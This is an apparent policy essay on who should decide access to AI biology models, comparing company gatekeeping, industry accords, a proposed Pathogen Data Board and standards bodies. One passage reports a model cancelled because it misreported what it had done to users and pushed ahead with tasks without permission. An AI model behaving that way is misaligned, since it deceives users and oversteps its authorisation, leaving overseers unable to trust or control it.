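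Hong and colleagues compared AI without safety classifiers to no AI, so their trial measured the effect of the models, not of the restrictions. A similar trial, again using a harmless virus, could give one group a model with its normal public safeguards and another group the version for trusted users. If both groups did equally well, the safeguards would be adding little protection at that level of skill. A second trial could give working biologists the same two versions and record how much useful research each group completed.

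## Who should have the final say?

Even a perfect trial would measure only how much a model helps people. Someone would still have to decide how much help is too much, and who may use the model anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, its own staff made both decisions, and critics questioned whether a private company should.

### The company as gatekeeper

TIME's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) reported the objection eight days after the launch. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said companies don't get to choose how much toxic waste goes into his child's drinking water, because "this is the government's decision". Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, also thought the federal government had a role. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out in *How to Say No to the Next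 AI Release* that the leading AI companies largely defined the risk thresholds themselves.

The people quoted in the article disagreed about who should have the authority to restrict access, but none of them said that OpenAI should have given Rosalind to everyone. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience found it frustrating that chatbots refuse researchers' questions about viruses, but thought the refusals were right.

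Leahy's comparison is convincing about who should have authority, but less convincing about measurement. A water regulator can measure a pollutant and compare the result with a limit, but nobody can measure a biology model's risk in a similar way. A government that took over the decision now would probably have to start with the companies' own tests.

The main argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they know their models best and can act before anyone else has seen a problem. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026 because the model had got worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But those faults also made it a worse product. A company would find it harder to hold back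 a model that was dangerous because it was very good at biology.

Google DeepMind's Helen King said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that if a model reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards, "we would not be launching". But the company itself decides whether a model has reached that level and what counts as a launch. It classes access for trusted researchers as a "low-risk" restricted release.

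Users sometimes get a company to change its mind. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it weakened the model's help with some AI research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* describes how developers and researchers protested, and how Anthropic quickly agreed to notify people whenever the restriction applied. The protest worked as a kind of appeal, but AI developers are a large and vocal group, and a few virologists with the same complaint might not have succeeded.

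A developer's knowledge is a good reason to require it to supply the evidence, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone what that evidence means for everyone else.

### Committees and industry agreements

University committees know the scientists, but their universities benefit from popular models, and one lenient committee can undo the caution of all the others. Bloomfield and colleagues add that, under US rules, review board members regularly have to weigh the costs and benefits of studies far outside their expertise.

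Industry groups have more expertise and can agree on a practice faster than most legislatures. The latest American attempt is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

- internal controls on models, covering biosecurity and chemical threats among other things;
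- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could therefore start work before there are any standards to audit against. They will also check whether a company's controls work, which is a different question from whether its biological threshold is in the right place.

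Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors too, because careful auditors can lose business to less thorough ones. The writer has an obvious interest in such rules, but the point is sound, since a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

### Four principles and a Pathogen Data Board

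Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a decision-maker that was neither a company nor a funder. They took four principles from the successes and failures of US research oversight:

- The rules should be clear enough that reviewers treat like cases alike, with little room for local opinion.
- A neutral arbiter should enforce them, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons.
- Researchers should get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and have a clear way to appeal.
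- The rules should bind all scientists, not just those with government money.

Under the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write and regularly revise the rules that assign new data to a level. For example, a rule might assign more than a certain number of binding measurements from a named virus family to BDL-3. The Board, or a smaller group of its members, would also review the more concerning types of experiment.

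It would delegate the rest. A researcher would classify her data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board, and an institutional or regional committee would check her classification. If she disagreed with the committee, she could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the Environmental Protection Agency and the health department already allow appeals to independent tribunals.

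This is a better use of local committees than asking them to weigh pandemic risk against scientific benefit. Under a good rule, the committee would mostly need to establish which virus the researcher is studying, what she is measuring and how much data she will collect. The Board then has the difficult job of writing rules that precise for a field that changes every few months.

Bloomfield and colleagues don't say who would appoint the Board's members, who could dismiss them or what would happen to a scientist who ignored the rules. Their list of experts may also be too short. Edward You represented the FBI when the government wrote its first guidance on DNA screening. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he says he would now invite people who understand logistics and customer relationships. The original group was good at spotting dangerous sequences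 but did much less to understand customers' intentions.

The Board would also govern data rather than models. If it knew which data were dangerous, it would have much of the expertise needed to rate models trained on them, but Congress would have to give it that job.

### Evaluation that governments require

Some of the same researchers had already proposed governing the models themselves. In August 2024 Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, called on governments to require that advanced biological models be evaluated before release, whoever had paid for the work. The group, led from Johns Hopkins University, argued that society doesn't rely on scientists' promises alone to protect trial volunteers or keep live Ebola virus contained. Academics who build models are under pressure to publish quickly, and many know little about biosecurity.

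A US agency would test a narrow class of models and could impose safety measures, such as limiting access or allowing only hosted use. It would set its thresholds before testing and treat openness as the default. The class would consist of models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained on especially sensitive data that are not widely available, even if they used less computing power.

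The second category would matter much more at first, since even ESM3-large falls far below that computing threshold. But someone has to decide which data are especially sensitive, and that would be the Pathogen Data Board's job. The two proposals fit together well, since the agency could use the Board's data levels to decide which models to test.

The US government has instead kept its reviews voluntary. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order on government review of the most powerful models, hours before he was due to sign it. R&D World observed that OpenAI then set its own terms for early government access in biology. The order that followed in June created a review that companies can decline, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary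 safeguards aren't enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis.

A government agency is the only candidate that can make binding rules for everyone in a country and answer to its voters. But it is hard to assume that such an agency would be competent and free from political pressure when the current federal testing centre has little money and has stopped publishing its findings.

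### A standards body that industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise in July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, because good testers and large computers are expensive. At first, companies would volunteer their leading models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

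Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. Independent members would hold a majority on its board, with other seats for industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

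The company heads disagree about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Altman prefers a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

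Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body like FINRA could work but see several weaknesses in the plan. Companies would pay for their own evaluation, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in 2008. Outside testers now see only what each company chooses to show them. Allied governments may not accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

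To address the conflict of interest, they propose that neutral funders pay for writing the standards, industry pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions such as RAND run the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This is a sensible approach, although finding enough neutral funding may be difficult.

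For biology, the plan's scope is a bigger problem. Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models developed by universities and start-ups, and a specialised model might never meet benchmarks written for general-purpose AI. Yet Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that open biological tools and data, including those from academia, worry her more than drug companies' proprietary ones. The standards body could cover the riskiest of these tools by adding a benchmark for particular biological abilities that applies to models of any size.

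### Overreach and scientific speech

Some critics fear the government more than the companies. After requests from the US government delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warned that an increasingly authoritarian government might be tempted to shape how models describe the world. This worry applies mainly to chatbots, but biology also has politically sensitive subjects, such as vaccines. An official who can block a model for safety reasons could also block one because he dislikes its answers about them.

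Others fear that large companies will benefit. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A 30-day review is a minor burden for Google but might be a serious one for a start-up.

For academics, the main concern is the freedom to publish. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say that the importance of free expression should make governments wary of restricting access to data. Requiring a scientist to get permission before posting a model goes further, because it resembles a licence to publish. She could still describe her methods and results without posting the weights, but her work would be harder to check.

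Narrow rules, written reasons, deadlines and an appeal to someone outside the agency all reduce these dangers. Leaving the decision to companies doesn't avoid them, because a company can also refuse a scientist for a bad reason, and she can't vote it out.

### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who classifies | Independence | Who is covered | Deadline | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
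| Company access schemes (existing) | The developer | None | Its own models and customers | None published | None announced | Users can lose access |
| NIH Guidelines (existing) | Researcher, then university committee | At least two outside members | Institutions with NIH money for such research | Set locally | None to NIH | Loss of funding |
| Frontier Model Forum thresholds (existing) | Each member | None | Member companies | None | None | None |
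| White House Accord (existing) | Each company | Auditor hired by the company; independent board committee | Six companies | For setting up controls only | None | None |
| EU AI Act (existing) | Developer, using set criteria; the Commission can add models | Public authority | General-purpose models in the EU | No approval needed before release | EU courts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
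| Pathogen Data Board (proposed) | Researcher and committee; the Board for riskier work | Separate from funders and companies | Everyone producing new pathogen data | Guaranteed, length not set | Independent body | Not specified |
| Mandatory evaluation, 2024 (proposed) | Federal agency | Public authority | All advanced biological models | Speedy, length not set | None set out | Agency could restrict release |
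| Hassabis's standards body (proposed) | The body, using its own tests | Industry money, majority-independent board | Frontier models from any country | Review up to 30 days before release | None set out | None at first; later, no US release |
| Altman's international forum (proposed) | The forum | Led by the US | Countries and companies | Unclear | Unclear | Loss of access to models and markets |

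### Four hard cases

NIH both funds biologists and oversees them. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that this has protected academic autonomy, but they worry that it gives too much power to people who aren't objective about the risks. A funder may be lenient with a programme it chose to support, and a scientist may not want to challenge the agency that will judge her next grant application. Bloomfield and colleagues would still let NIH write the first version of the data rules if Congress were slow, because NIH could act sooner. Such temporary arrangements tend to last. NIH still runs the biosafety Guidelines it issued in 1976, so any stopgap for AI should have an expiry date.

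A company that rates its own product has a more direct conflict of interest than the credit-rating agencies, which judged other people's bonds. Anthropic, for example, judges Mythos and then sells it. Hiring an auditor under the Accord would only reduce the conflict to the one the agencies had, because the auditor would still depend on the company for repeat business. To address this, all the companies could pay into a common fund for audits, and a public body could assign the auditors.

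Rules attached to grants don't cover privately funded work. Hassabis's plan would cover the largest companies but exempt most academic models. Even together, they would not cover a small, privately funded biotechnology company with a specialised model. Only a general law would cover academic labs, the largest companies and small companies like this one, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues address their proposal first to Congress.

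The hardest case is a model from a country with no rules. Of the 59 publications on biological models that Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues counted in 2024, 83% had an author in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had an American author. Rules from a few governments could therefore have covered most of the field then, though the distribution may have changed since. Even so, one laboratory outside those rules can supply everyone else by publishing its model's weights.

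Hassabis would apply his tests to models from any country, but exclusion from the US market would do little to deter a group that gives its model away. Altman's forum would use access to frontier models and markets to persuade countries to comply. Nuclear inspectors can look for large facilities and count physical material, an advantage the forum would lack. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests starting with the framework that AI companies offered the G7 governments in June, but adding government and civil society members and making the results enforceable. That could bind the largest companies within a few years, though it probably wouldn't reach a university in a country outside the G7.

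A model can also go unreviewed in a regulated country if its developer never releases it. After Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025, Lawfare pointed out that another company might already be using an equally capable model internally, perhaps with little monitoring. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues propose giving evaluators access to unreleased systems.

### Separating the three decisions

Setting a model's risk tier, deciding who may use it and hearing complaints are different jobs. Different bodies can do them, and some already do, though much of this debate assumes that one body must have the final say. Microsoft's researchers did the work on weaknesses in DNA screening, for example, while a separate non-profit decides who may see the sensitive files. Under China's AI ethics rules, by contrast, a refused applicant appeals to the same committee that refused her.

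Suppose a biologist wants to publish a genome model trained on new measurements of viruses. An independent board would already have written the rule that assigns models to tiers based on their training data and capabilities. Her university's committee would apply the rule, or send the case to the board if the rule didn't fit. If the tier required managed access, a hosting organisation would check each user but couldn't change the tier. A tribunal would hear complaints from the biologist about her model's tier and from scientists the host turned away.

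Each body would then need only the expertise for its own job. The board would need virologists and AI specialists, while the host would need people who can verify an identity and judge whether a laboratory is real. The tribunal would need to be fair and able to see confidential evidence. None of them would earn more by approving a model or refusing a rival.

The same division could apply to hosted models such as Mythos and Rosalind. Anthropic and OpenAI would still test their models, run them and vet customers, because they have the staff and the computers. An outside board would set the biological threshold and decide whether a model had crossed it. Scientists who were refused access could appeal to an independent reviewer, whom the companies could appoint without waiting for a law.

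Adding more bodies could cause delays, so each would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if it misses one. For hosted access, at least in the lower tiers, a missed deadline could lead to temporary approval with close monitoring, since the host can withdraw access later. Temporary approval would be reckless for releasing the weights of a high-risk model, so a missed deadline should send that case straight to the tribunal, and the weights should stay private until the tribunal decides.
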